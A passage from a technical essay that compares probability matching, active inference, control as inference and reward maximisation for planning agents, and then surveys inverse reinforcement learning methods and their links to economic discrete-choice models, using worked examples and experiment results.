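A matcher gets some protection against a badly specified goal because it never commits entirely to one outcome, but one policy does better on average and another does better in the worst case. Suppose the designers are 80% sure that A is the right outcome and 20% sure that it is B, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Always choosing A is worth 0.8 on average, and matching is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If B turns out to be right, matching is worth 0.2 and always choosing A is worth nothing. Designers who care most about the worst case should prefer an even split, which is worth 0.5 whichever outcome is right.

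Matching a distribution over outcomes can also be dangerous. If the distribution gives a disaster a probability of 0.01, an agent that matches it overall will cause the disaster one time in a hundred, even when it could always prevent it. Setting the probability to zero gives an infinite score to every plan with any risk of disaster, so if all plans carry some risk, the agent cannot rank them. Matching can also require the agent to interfere with the world. If the distribution gives B a probability of 20%, but A would happen 99% of the time without the agent, the agent has to interfere until B happens 20% of the time.

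If the numbers measure how good the outcomes are, an agent that matches them fails to pursue the goal. Matching is right when the numbers are target frequencies, as for a scheduler that should give one team 80% of a computer's time and another team 20%. A reward maximiser can also do this if its state records the shares so far and its reward depends on them.

### When active inference maximises reward

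*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* makes the preference for each state proportional to exp(βR) and lets β grow without limit. The preferences then concentrate on the states with the highest reward, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent chooses the one with the highest entropy of future states minus expected ambiguity. In the lottery example, the reward difference between A and B is ln 4, and the agent switches from the lottery to A once β exceeds 1.8, where the preference for A is about 0.92. A moderately large β is enough in this example, but the threshold depends on the problem.

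Beyond one step, this holds only for sophisticated inference, because the standard scheme gives weight to later actions that the agent would abandon once it saw which state it had reached. The proof also requires known transition probabilities and exact inference. The usual implementation of sophisticated inference approximates the agent's beliefs, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

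Sharpening is unnecessary when the agent sees the state and every action has one certain result. The risk of an action is then −ln of the preference for the next state, so the log preference acts as an ordinary reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that, in such worlds, sophisticated inference with discounting is identical to reward maximisation.

### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Torresan and colleagues tested how the form of the distribution affects an agent that is still learning. Their agents had to cross a 3 × 3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. They could see where they were but did not know what their actions did. Each episode had five steps, which allowed four moves, and only 6 of the 256 possible plans reached the goal. A *hard* preference put nearly all its probability on one cell, while a *soft* one spread it out according to distance from that cell. *Shaped*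 preferences changed at each step to mark out a path, while unshaped ones specified only the final goal. The researchers trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

All the agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft, shaped preferences took until about the seventeenth episode to reach it reliably, and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, performance improved, dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of the agents succeeding in most later episodes. Of a possible 20% of their time at the goal, the agents without shaping spent 15% there with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. With ten agents of each kind, that gap is too small to mean much. The agents without shaping learned more about the grid than those with shaping, and found all six routes.

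Agents do better when they are told the path, as expected. Unshaped agents make mistakes because they can rate an untried plan above one that reaches the goal. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal cell 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01. A familiar plan that reaches the goal on the fourth move passes through three other cells first, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an untried plan leads, it spreads its predictions evenly over the nine cells. The untried plan's risk is then 1.91 per step, or only 7.6 in total. Under cross-entropy, the familiar plan would win, with 13.9 against 16.4 for the untried plan.

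Torresan and colleagues regard this as a hidden drive to explore, on top of the explicit information terms, because trying the plan removes the uncertainty that made it attractive. The effect is also a drawback of comparing distributions rather than adding up rewards. Soft preferences reduce it. The agents mostly reached the goal anyway, because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next.

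### An agent without preferred outcomes

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues introduced the maximum occupancy principle, which uses neither rewards nor preferences. The agent acts to make its future sequence of actions and states as varied as possible. In its simplest form, which counts only the variety of actions, the principle is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero. The agent still avoids death, because a dead agent has only one "action" left and can produce no more variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that this depends on using entropy itself. An agent that instead minimised its divergence from a uniform choice among the available actions soon died, because a dead agent with one option has zero divergence from that choice.

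*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares the maximum occupancy principle with active inference on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, food restores 15 units up to a maximum of 30, and the agent dies at zero. The agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. Both agents used the same beliefs, a discount factor of 0.99 and a full calculation of future values. The active inference agent had equal preferences for all living states and a very low preference for death.

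The active inference agent's precision determined how it lived. At 0.5 it roamed over most of the grid and survived for 539 steps on average. At 10 it survived for 4,883 steps but almost never left one food source. The fairest comparison is at a precision of 0.8, where the two agents lived about equally long and acted about equally randomly:

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
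| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that maximum occupancy achieves exploration and survival together, while active inference gets more of one only by giving up some of the other. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. Observations are informative only at the food sources, so the ambiguity term pulls the agent there at every step. They expect that an active inference agent would explore more widely if the uncertainty were spread over more of the world.

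The penalty for death is a more serious problem. The stated preference for death is one in a million, which implies a penalty of 1,382 at this discount factor. The main experiments used 100 because it kept the agent's behaviour varied, but that corresponds to a preference of 0.37, which is hardly an aversion. With a penalty of 1,382, the active inference agent lived far longer and used much less of the grid. The comparison shows that variety of actions and closeness to preferred outcomes are different aims, but it gives little guidance on whether a designer should write a given goal as a reward or as a distribution.

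### Testing whether the encoding matters

A direct test would give two agents the same world model, planner and rule for choosing actions, and set one agent's reward equal to the logarithm of the other's preferences. The experimenters would tune each agent's temperature separately, so that a difference in randomness could not pass for a difference in goals. Neither grid-world study did this, since Torresan and colleagues compared only active inference agents and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote changed the goal itself. The examples above suggest what to look for:

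- Offered a sure A or a lottery with the preferred odds, only the active inference agent should choose the lottery.
- Moving the randomness from the state to the reading should change the active inference agent's choice and leave the reward maximiser's alone.
- Adding a second button for B should not change how often B occurs if the agent is really matching its outcomes.

The test is harder with people or animals because some reward can explain almost any one set of choices, especially if the reward may depend on beliefs. Researchers would have to fit both models to one set of choices and then see which better predicts new choices after the odds change. For engineers, the useful evidence would be whether designers who specify a distribution over outcomes make fewer or less harmful mistakes than designers who specify a reward for the same task.

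## Which kind of inference amounts to planning?

Control as inference and active inference both use Bayesian inference to choose actions, but standard Bayesian inference isn't enough for either. Levine had to hold the dynamics fixed to stop the agent from assuming that chance events would go its way. Active inference uses variational free energy for past observations and a different quantity, expected free energy, for future ones. Researchers therefore disagree about whether planning is an ordinary inference problem or needs something extra.

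### Four kinds of inference

The word "inference" covers several calculations. *Marginal* inference is the exact conditioning on success described earlier, which takes every trajectory into account. *Most-probable* inference finds the single likeliest trajectory. *Marginal most-probable* inference finds the fixed plan most likely to succeed, summing over the possible random outcomes. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) point out in *What type of inference is planning?* that papers on planning as inference use all three. When actions have uncertain results, none of the three exactly matches planning.

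To compare them, they write each calculation as a search for the distribution q over trajectories that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\tau\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t\ln p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]+\text{entropy terms}\Big)$$

where τ is the temperature. The calculations differ only in the weights they put on the entropies at each step. The table assumes a known starting state.

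| Kind of inference | Next state, given state and action | Action, given state | Action, ignoring state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1 | 0 | Posterior over trajectories |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 0 | Best policy |
| Marginal most-probable | 1 | 1 | −1 | Best fixed plan |
| Most-probable | 0 | 0 | 0 | Likeliest trajectory |

"Best" here means having the highest average of exp(total reward/τ). In the marginal most-probable row, the two action entropies combine into a negative term whose size measures how much the action depends on the state, so the calculation penalises an agent for reacting to what happens. In the earlier two-move example, where the best plan earned 20 and the best policy 30, it would choose the plan that earns 20 at a high temperature.

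### What the action-entropy term does

Combining the next-state entropy with the log transition probabilities gives a KL divergence, and the objective for marginal inference becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t R\Big]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]+\tau\sum_t H_q(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The middle term penalises an agent for assuming that chance will favour it, by τ for each unit of divergence from the true probabilities. Raising the temperature τ increases this penalty. Under marginal inference, however, it also increases the bonus for random actions in the last term, so an agent at a very high temperature is realistic about chance but indifferent between actions.

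Planning inference removes the last term, which allows the temperature to rise without limit. In the limit, any departure from the true probabilities is penalised too heavily to be worthwhile, and the agent maximises expected reward. The problem then becomes a standard linear program for solving an MDP.

The correction removes optimism only when the temperature is high. In the Safe/Risky problem, planning inference at a temperature of 1 chooses Risky every time, whereas marginal inference chooses it 58% of the time. Planning inference switches to Safe only when the temperature exceeds about 1.64. At a fixed temperature, the correction penalises only random actions, although *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* describes it as penalising plans that rely on luck.

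This analysis also explains Levine's repair, which holds the dynamics fixed by hand. The same maximum-entropy policy follows if the agent keeps a fixed bonus α for action entropy while the penalty for relying on luck grows without limit. The modeller still has to choose this limit, and the reason for choosing it is that expected reward is the right standard for an agent that cannot influence chance.

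### Why older methods work when chance plays little part

When every action has one certain result, believing in any other result carries an infinite penalty, so the agent cannot assume good luck. It also has no unexpected results to react to. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that planning, most-probable and marginal most-probable inference reach the same optimum in this case. Attias's early method, which used most-probable inference, is therefore sound in a deterministic world. Marginal inference also chooses well in such a world if the only question is whether the agent reaches its goal, but it gives the wrong value for the plan.

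When outcomes are uncertain, most-probable inference can choose a much worse action. Suppose one action always succeeds, by one of ten equally likely routes, and another succeeds by a single route 20% of the time. The most probable successful trajectory uses the second action, because its one route has probability 0.2 and each of the first action's routes has probability 0.1. Marginal most-probable inference avoids this mistake by adding up the probabilities of the ten routes, but it still fixes the actions in advance, so they can't depend on what happens along the way. It is also intractable even for an ordinary MDP, whereas planning inference needs only one backward pass, which is the Bellman recursion.

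The practical gain is for problems whose states have so many parts that listing the states is impossible. *Value belief propagation* passes messages between the parts, as the standard approximation for marginal inference does, but with the planning weights. It may not converge. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested it on 5,000 random problems small enough to solve exactly. Exact most-probable and marginal most-probable inference did better when the dynamics were nearly deterministic, but value belief propagation, though approximate, did best when the dynamics were very random.

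The experiments also included six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each. In the four domains with less than 5% of the maximum possible randomness, the new method was competitive with the best existing ones. In the other two, with 18% and 23%, it clearly beat the leading planner based on marginal most-probable inference. None of the six was as random as the synthetic problems on which the new method's lead was largest.

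### Is expected free energy a free energy?

Active inference needs more than a correction for planning, because it scores actions by expected free energy, which also rewards gaining information. Proponents have often argued that this reward follows from the free energy principle, since an agent that minimises free energy now should choose actions that minimise the free energy it expects later. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) agree that expected free energy makes agents curious, but they reject this argument because they deny that expected free energy is free energy extended into the future.

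Variational free energy compares the belief an agent forms *after* an observation with its model. The natural extension averages this comparison over the observations that a plan u is likely to produce:

$$F_{\text{future}}(u)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid u)}\big[\ln q(s\mid o)-\ln p_C(o,s)\big]$$

Expected free energy has ln q(s|u), the belief *before* the observation, in place of ln q(s|o). The average difference between the two is the information gain, so

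$$G(u)=F_{\text{future}}(u)-\text{information gain}$$

The agent's curiosity comes entirely from subtracting the expected information gain. Ordinary free energy penalises a large change of belief as complexity, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that its natural extension to the future actively discourages exploration.

In the coin-under-the-cup example, an agent using expected free energy at unit precision lifted the cup with probability 2/3. If the preferences replace the likelihood p(o|s), the future free energy is 1.386 for the cup and 0.693 for the screen, so the agent lifts the cup with probability 1/3. If the modeller instead writes the preferred future as p_C(o) q(s|o), as active inference usually does, the future free energy is 0.693 for both actions, so the agent lifts the cup with probability 1/2. Whether the natural extension discourages exploration therefore depends on where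 the modeller puts the preferences, but neither version encourages it.

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the *free energy of the expected future*, which is the KL divergence from the predicted joint distribution of states and observations to the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) uses the same objective and includes the model's unknown parameters. The objective has a clear origin and contains an information-gain term. But if inference is exact and the preferred distribution is written as p_C(o) q(s|o), it reduces to the KL divergence from predicted to preferred observations. The cup and the screen then both score zero, so an information-gain term in the objective does not guarantee that the agent will be curious.

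Proponents had already tried to define a single free energy that also covers the future. Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, treated future observations as unknowns about which the agent holds beliefs, like states and plans. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) looks for one definition from which all the usual forms of the score follow. One candidate yields every form, but it has no known justification and restricts what the agent may prefer, because its preferences over observations must match what the likelihood predicts under some belief about the states. In *Crying Baby*, for instance, a caregiver who ignores the baby hears crying between 10% and 80% of the time, depending on how likely the baby is to be hungry, so no belief about hunger fits a preference for crying 5% of the time. The other candidate has a justification but yields only two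 of the forms.

### Epistemic priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries answer the objection in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* by changing the model instead of the objective. They keep variational free energy and multiply the generative model by the preferences and by three *epistemic priors*:

$$\tilde p(u)\propto\exp\big(H[q(s\mid u)]\big)$$

$$\tilde p(s)\propto\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta\mid s)}H[q(o\mid s,\theta)]\big)$$

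$$\tilde p(o,s)\propto\exp\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\theta\mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid s))\big)$$

Here θ stands for fixed facts that the agent does not know, such as which arm of a maze holds the reward. The first prior favours plans with varied results. A plan with two equally likely results has twice the prior probability of a plan with one certain result. The second prior favours states that produce predictable observations, and the third favours observations that reveal θ.

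With these priors, the free energy equals the average expected free energy of the plans, plus a complexity penalty for beliefs that depart from the model, plus a constant. Expected free energy planning can therefore be written as ordinary free energy minimisation. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to produce this decomposition, so the curiosity comes from what they added. Their result therefore does not refute Millidge and colleagues, who denied that curiosity follows from the natural extension of free energy.

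In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues then prove that the priors have the same effect as adding entropy terms to the free energy, and argue that a proper planner also needs the planning correction. The table gives the weight of each added term at every step. The agent minimises the total, so a positive weight is a penalty and a negative weight is a bonus.

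| Objective | Action, given state | Next state, given state and action | Observation, given state and θ | Observation, given state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy planning | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-minimising planning | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Epistemic priors alone | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Full expected free energy planning | +1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The action penalty is the planning correction, and it cancels the bonus for randomness already in free energy. The next-state bonus turns the cross-entropy with the preferences into a divergence from them, so the agent matches the preferences rather than maximising them.

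The observation terms penalise ambiguity and reward novelty, which is the expected information about θ. One of the two units of observation entropy given θ is the ambiguity penalty, and the other combines with the last column to give the novelty reward. Suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, and a sensor reads it correctly 90% of the time. The ambiguity is 0.325 and the novelty 0.368, so the reading scores 0.043 higher than a sensor that always shows a blank. If the sensor is right only 80% of the time, the ambiguity is 0.500 and the novelty 0.193, so the agent prefers the blank sensor. The break-even accuracy is about 89%. An agent that valued only information would never prefer the blank sensor, however noisy the other one was.

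Even proponents of active inference have not settled on which terms it includes. In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) used different terms, with only a bonus for next-state entropy and a penalty for observation entropy. Their version does not reward novelty or decisive action.

### Can a prior depend on the answer?

A prior is normally set before inference starts, but epistemic priors contain q, the distribution that inference is supposed to produce. The agent must therefore find a q that is optimal under priors calculated from that same q, which is a fixed-point problem. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge this and report that gradient-based optimisation converged reliably in all their environments.

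Circular definitions of this kind are not unusual in computation, and writing the priors as entropy terms removes the circularity from the notation, leaving one well-defined function of q to optimise. But this function is no longer the free energy of any model fixed in advance, so applying Bayes' rule to such a model would not give the answer, even with unlimited computing power. The same is true of planning inference, but it at least has a plain meaning, since it finds the policy with the highest average exponential reward.

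The circularity disappears if the agent's beliefs about the future must match its model's forecasts. The agent can then calculate the priors before it starts planning, the complexity term is zero, and the result is the usual softmax over expected free energy. The priors add no information beyond the expected free energy itself. If these beliefs are free to vary, the new formulation does more than reproduce that softmax, but the agent can again believe in good luck with only a finite penalty.

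Whether this counts as inference depends on what the word is used for. The word accurately describes the algorithms, and it is useful because message passing and other approximations carry over. But calling this inference gives no independent reason to value information, since an engineer could add the same terms to a reward function. The claim that one principle governs both perception and planning requires such a reason.

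### The maze experiments

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* tests the priors in three environments. In the T-maze, one of two arms holds a reward, and a cue in another location shows which. The Reactivity Maze, based on a test designed by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, adds chance. The agent receives 1 for finishing at the right goal, −1 for the wrong goal and 0.33 for a safe location. Reaching the cue identifies the right goal but then moves the agent to a random location, so a plan fixed in advance will usually miss the goal. In DoorKey, the agent sees only the nine squares around it and must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 35 steps.

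The table shows success rates over 200 episodes in each of the first two mazes and 100 in DoorKey, with the mean reward in the Reactivity Maze in brackets.

| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% (1.00) | 89% |
| Planning correction only | 52% | 17% (0.18) | 89% |
| Neither | 48% | 0% (0.33) | 4% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% (0.96) | not run |
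| Expected free energy, plan by plan | 100% | 61% (0.56) | not run |

In the T-maze, the agents without an information term never visited the cue. Each always chose the same arm, so they succeeded about half the time. Scoring plans one at a time was enough in this maze because moves are deterministic. In the Reactivity Maze, agents using that method visited the cue in only 66% of episodes, since no single plan makes good use of the cue. The Python library used for the last two methods must list every state and observation, which is impossible in DoorKey.

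The planning correction made the agent do worse in the Reactivity Maze. Without the cue, guessing a goal is worth 0 on average, so an agent that maximised expected reward would always take the safe 0.33. The corrected agent did so in only 64% of episodes. This may be because planning inference is still somewhat optimistic. At a temperature of 1, it values the guess at ln(½e + ½e⁻¹) = 0.43, more than the safe 0.33. The uncorrected agent always chose safety, possibly because every action is equally good once the agent is safe, so it gets the full bonus for acting randomly.

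In DoorKey, the epistemic priors did not raise the success rate above that of the planning correction, and episodes, including failed ones, took 31 steps on average instead of 27. The authors explain that the agent sees the key and door as it moves around and does not need a separate cue. They attribute the 4% to the agent failing to coordinate the steps of the task without the planning correction. This does not explain why the priors do equally well, because they do not include the correction either. Perhaps the reward for information leads the agent to the key and the door.

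### The grid-world experiments

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* reports 1,000 episodes in each of three further environments. In *Frozen Lake*, the agent must avoid holes and can switch on a scan that makes its sensors nearly perfect from then on. In *RockSample*, it can check three rocks with a noisy sensor before deciding which to collect, or it can leave for a reward of 1. In *Wumpus World*, it looks for gold among hidden dangers, and each scan improves its sensors for only one step.

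| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and next-state terms | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier scheme with epistemic priors | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier scheme recalculates the priors between rounds of inference and has no novelty term. It learns to scan in Frozen Lake because scanning permanently reduces ambiguity. In RockSample, a check provides only information about θ, so the earlier scheme's agent walks straight to the exit, while the full method collects 98.7% of the good rocks. The paper credits the better result to both the novelty term and the joint optimisation of all the terms, but the comparison changes both at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The full method also needs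 a damping setting chosen by hand for each environment, and the usual convergence guarantees for message passing do not apply to it.

These tasks are small enough to show what each term does, and they show clearly that the information terms make this type of planner seek information, but not that a planner needs such terms. Apart from sophisticated inference, the planners in both papers either fix their future actions in advance or choose them according to the state, so they cannot represent "go left if the cue says left". A cue therefore has no value for them unless the designer adds one. A planner that works with belief states can represent that rule, and it would visit the cue even if it were scored on reward alone. Sophisticated inference does work with belief states, but its score also rewards information, so its results in the two mazes cannot show whether reward would have been enough.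 Neither paper tests a belief-state planner that maximises reward alone, although RockSample is a standard problem for such planners.

The claim that active inference also needs the planning correction has even less experimental support. In the grid world, every method except the plainest includes the correction, so no experiment there tested the full method without it. In the maze experiments, the agents with epistemic priors succeeded without it.

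A better experiment would switch the planning correction and the information terms on and off independently, in environments with much more randomness, and would include a reward-maximising belief-state planner with the same model and amount of computation. It should also offer the agent information that cannot help it earn reward. A reward maximiser would never give up reward to get that information, while an agent that minimises expected free energy sometimes would. If the information terms still raised total reward on large problems, where exact belief-state planning is impossible, they would be useful as an approximation. Showing that they follow from free energy would require a mathematical derivation that does not assume them from the start.

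## Methods for inferring rewards from behaviour

To reason from actions back to goals, an observer first fixes a rule π_R(a|s) for how likely an agent with reward function R is to take each action. For a record D of observed states and actions, Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(R\mid D)\;\propto\;p(R)\prod_{t}\pi_R(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Methods of inverse reinforcement learning differ mainly in the rule they assume the agent uses to choose actions, and in whether they keep the whole posterior over reward functions or only the best-fitting one. Some people use these methods to teach a machine a task for which nobody can write down a good reward, while others want to understand the agent itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the example of health economists who use physicians' treatment choices to estimate how the physicians weigh risks against benefits.

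### Assuming that the agent is optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started with the strictest rule, that the agent always takes a best action. They described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the condition is that for every state s and every alternative action a,

$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s')\;\geq\;\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

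Here V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the observed policy. It is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality, and standard solvers can handle all the conditions together.

The set of solutions is usually large. Suppose an observer watches a caregiver who feeds the baby whenever it is visibly hungry and otherwise ignores it. The observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor of 0.9, but not how the caregiver weighs hunger against effort. (Since effort depends on the action, each side of the inequality must also include the immediate reward.) If each step of hunger carries a penalty of 10, this behaviour is optimal for any feeding penalty between 0.9 and 47.4. The true penalty is 5, but 45 would also fit. A reward of zero everywhere would fit too, because it makes every policy optimal.

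Ng and Russell therefore added a second criterion, which favours rewards that make the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives. In the baby example, feeding is better than ignoring by some margin when the baby is hungry, and ignoring is better than feeding by some margin when it is sated. A feeding cost of 8.3 makes the smaller of these margins as large as possible. The observations fit a cost of 5 just as well, so the choice of 8.3 comes from the criterion.

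In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals, so an imitator that matches a driver's expected totals earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. The imitator can therefore copy a performance without knowing exactly what the performer values, but it may go wrong in situations where the features trade off differently.

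### Boltzmann rationality and Bayesian inference

People make mistakes, which the assumption of strict optimality rules out. If a caregiver usually feeds a hungry baby but once ignores it, that assumption implies that the two actions have exactly the same value. The usual remedy is to assume *Boltzmann rationality*, meaning that people choose actions by the softmax rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where β is the rationality parameter.

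Suppose that under one hypothesis, option A is worth 1 more than option B to a person, and under another, B is worth 1 more than A. Under Boltzmann rationality, each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by exp(β). If the odds start even and β is 1, three choices of A raise them to 20 to 1. If β is 5, a single choice of A raises them to 148 to 1. The observer's confidence therefore depends on the assumed value of β as well as on the person's choices.

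An observer who doesn't know β can give it a prior too. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 5, one choice of A gives odds of 6.3 to 1, and three give 70 to 1. Consistent choices are also evidence of a high β. After three choices of A, the probability that β is 5 rises from 0.5 to 0.70, whereas two choices of A and one of B would lower it to 0.03. The observer can learn about β in this way because the hypotheses fix the size of the difference at 1. If that size is also unknown, the observer can infer only its product with β from these choices.

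Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* in 2007 by applying this reasoning to Markov decision processes. Here, Q is the optimal value of an action under a candidate reward function. The space of reward functions is too large to search completely, so the method draws samples from the posterior. It keeps every reward function that both the prior and the behaviour allow, and a robot could use the range of remaining candidates to recognise when to ask its user a question. But the algorithm has to solve a planning problem for each candidate. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) report that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian methods only in fairly simple environments, such as small problems with discrete states.

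### Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed a method that scales better because it looks for a single reward function. Their maximum entropy method of 2008 begins with Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature totals. Many policies may match the demonstrator's totals, so the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. To enforce the match, the mathematics introduces one multiplier for each feature. The resulting policy is the same softmax policy that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning produces, with the multipliers θ as reward weights:

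$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

Here φ(s,a) is the list of features. Gleave and Toyer show that finding these weights is equivalent to finding the ones that make the demonstrations most likely. Without discounting, and with a known starting state s₁, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-V_\theta(s_1)+\text{constant}$$

where V_θ is the soft value defined earlier. The first term is the reward that the demonstrator collected, while the soft value rises when any good course of action is available. A reward function therefore fits well if it scores what the demonstrator did above what they could have done. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

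$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature totals minus the totals expected under the model. The algorithm repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, computes the feature totals of the resulting policy, and raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collected more of than the policy does.

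Suppose a person chooses A over B eight times out of ten, and the only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B. When the weight is 0, the model's probability of A is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight rises. It settles at ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where the model's probability of A is also 0.8. If the person always chooses A, the model's probability never reaches the observed share of 1, so the weight grows without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this, as a prior does in the Bayesian method.

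The likelihood also works when the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum. The feature-matching argument no longer applies, but Gleave and Toyer say the method still seems to work well in practice. Later versions avoid solving the whole planning problem at each step, and researchers have used them on simulated robots with continuous movements.

The 2008 method is sound only when each action has one certain result. Its measure of entropy covers the whole trajectory, and it splits into two parts:

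$$H(\text{trajectory})=\underbrace{\sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\sum_t H(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}}$$

Maximising the total entropy, which includes randomness from both the environment and the agent's choices, favours actions with unpredictable results just because they are unpredictable. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution a "bonus entropy". Ziebart's *maximum causal entropy* method (2010) leaves it out and maximises only the entropy of the agent's choices. "Causal" means that each action may depend on the past and present but not on later states.

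The difference affects what an observer infers. In the earlier Safe/Risky problem, Safe gives −1, and Risky gives 0 or −4 with equal probability. A causal-entropy agent with a temperature of 1 takes Risky 27% of the time. Suppose an observer knows everything except how bad the bad outcome is. If the observer simply multiplies the 2008 formula by the probabilities of the chance events, the predicted share of Risky never falls below 57.6%, however bad that outcome is, so no penalty can explain the 27%. If the agent instead takes Risky 58% of the time, this formula puts the bad outcome at about −4, while the causal method puts it at −1.35. An observer who used this formula for a causal-entropy agent would therefore greatly overestimate the agent's dislike of the bad outcome.

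### The same model in economics

Economists had reached the same choice probabilities by another route. In Daniel McFadden's random utility model of 1973, a person always takes the best option, but its value includes a part that the observer cannot see. John Rust extended the model in 1987 to decisions made over time. The agent chooses the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$$

where ε(a) is a private shock, such as a passing mood or a circumstance missing from the data. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the observer sees softmax probabilities. The scale of the shocks acts as the temperature, and the expected value of the best option is the soft maximum. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the resulting equations are identical to those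 of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

The two accounts imply different ways to help someone. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, apart from any shocks, and a person chooses A 73% of the time. If choosing B is a mistake, the person gets 0.73 on average, and a helper who always supplies A raises this to 1. If private shocks explain the choices of B, the person already gets ln(e + 1) = 1.31 on average, because they take B when it suits them better, and the same helper would lower this to 1. The choice frequencies are the same under both accounts, so the helper needs other grounds for choosing between them. Rawat and Rust favour the economists' account, since they see no clear reason why people should value randomness in their own choices.

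Economists usually want to predict behaviour under a new policy. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax had varied too little for past data to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated what Danish car owners want and then simulated their choices under other taxes. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most people better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

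Machine-learning researchers more often want a reward they can use to train or guide a system. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The reward model had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

### Inverting an active inference agent

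An active inference agent chooses plans with probabilities proportional to exp(−γG(u)), and the expected free energy G depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences. To infer what the agent wants, an observer therefore has to estimate its preferences, its beliefs and the precision γ together:

$$p(C,m,\gamma\mid D)\;\propto\;p(C,m,\gamma)\prod_t q(u_t\mid o_{1:t},C,m,\gamma)$$

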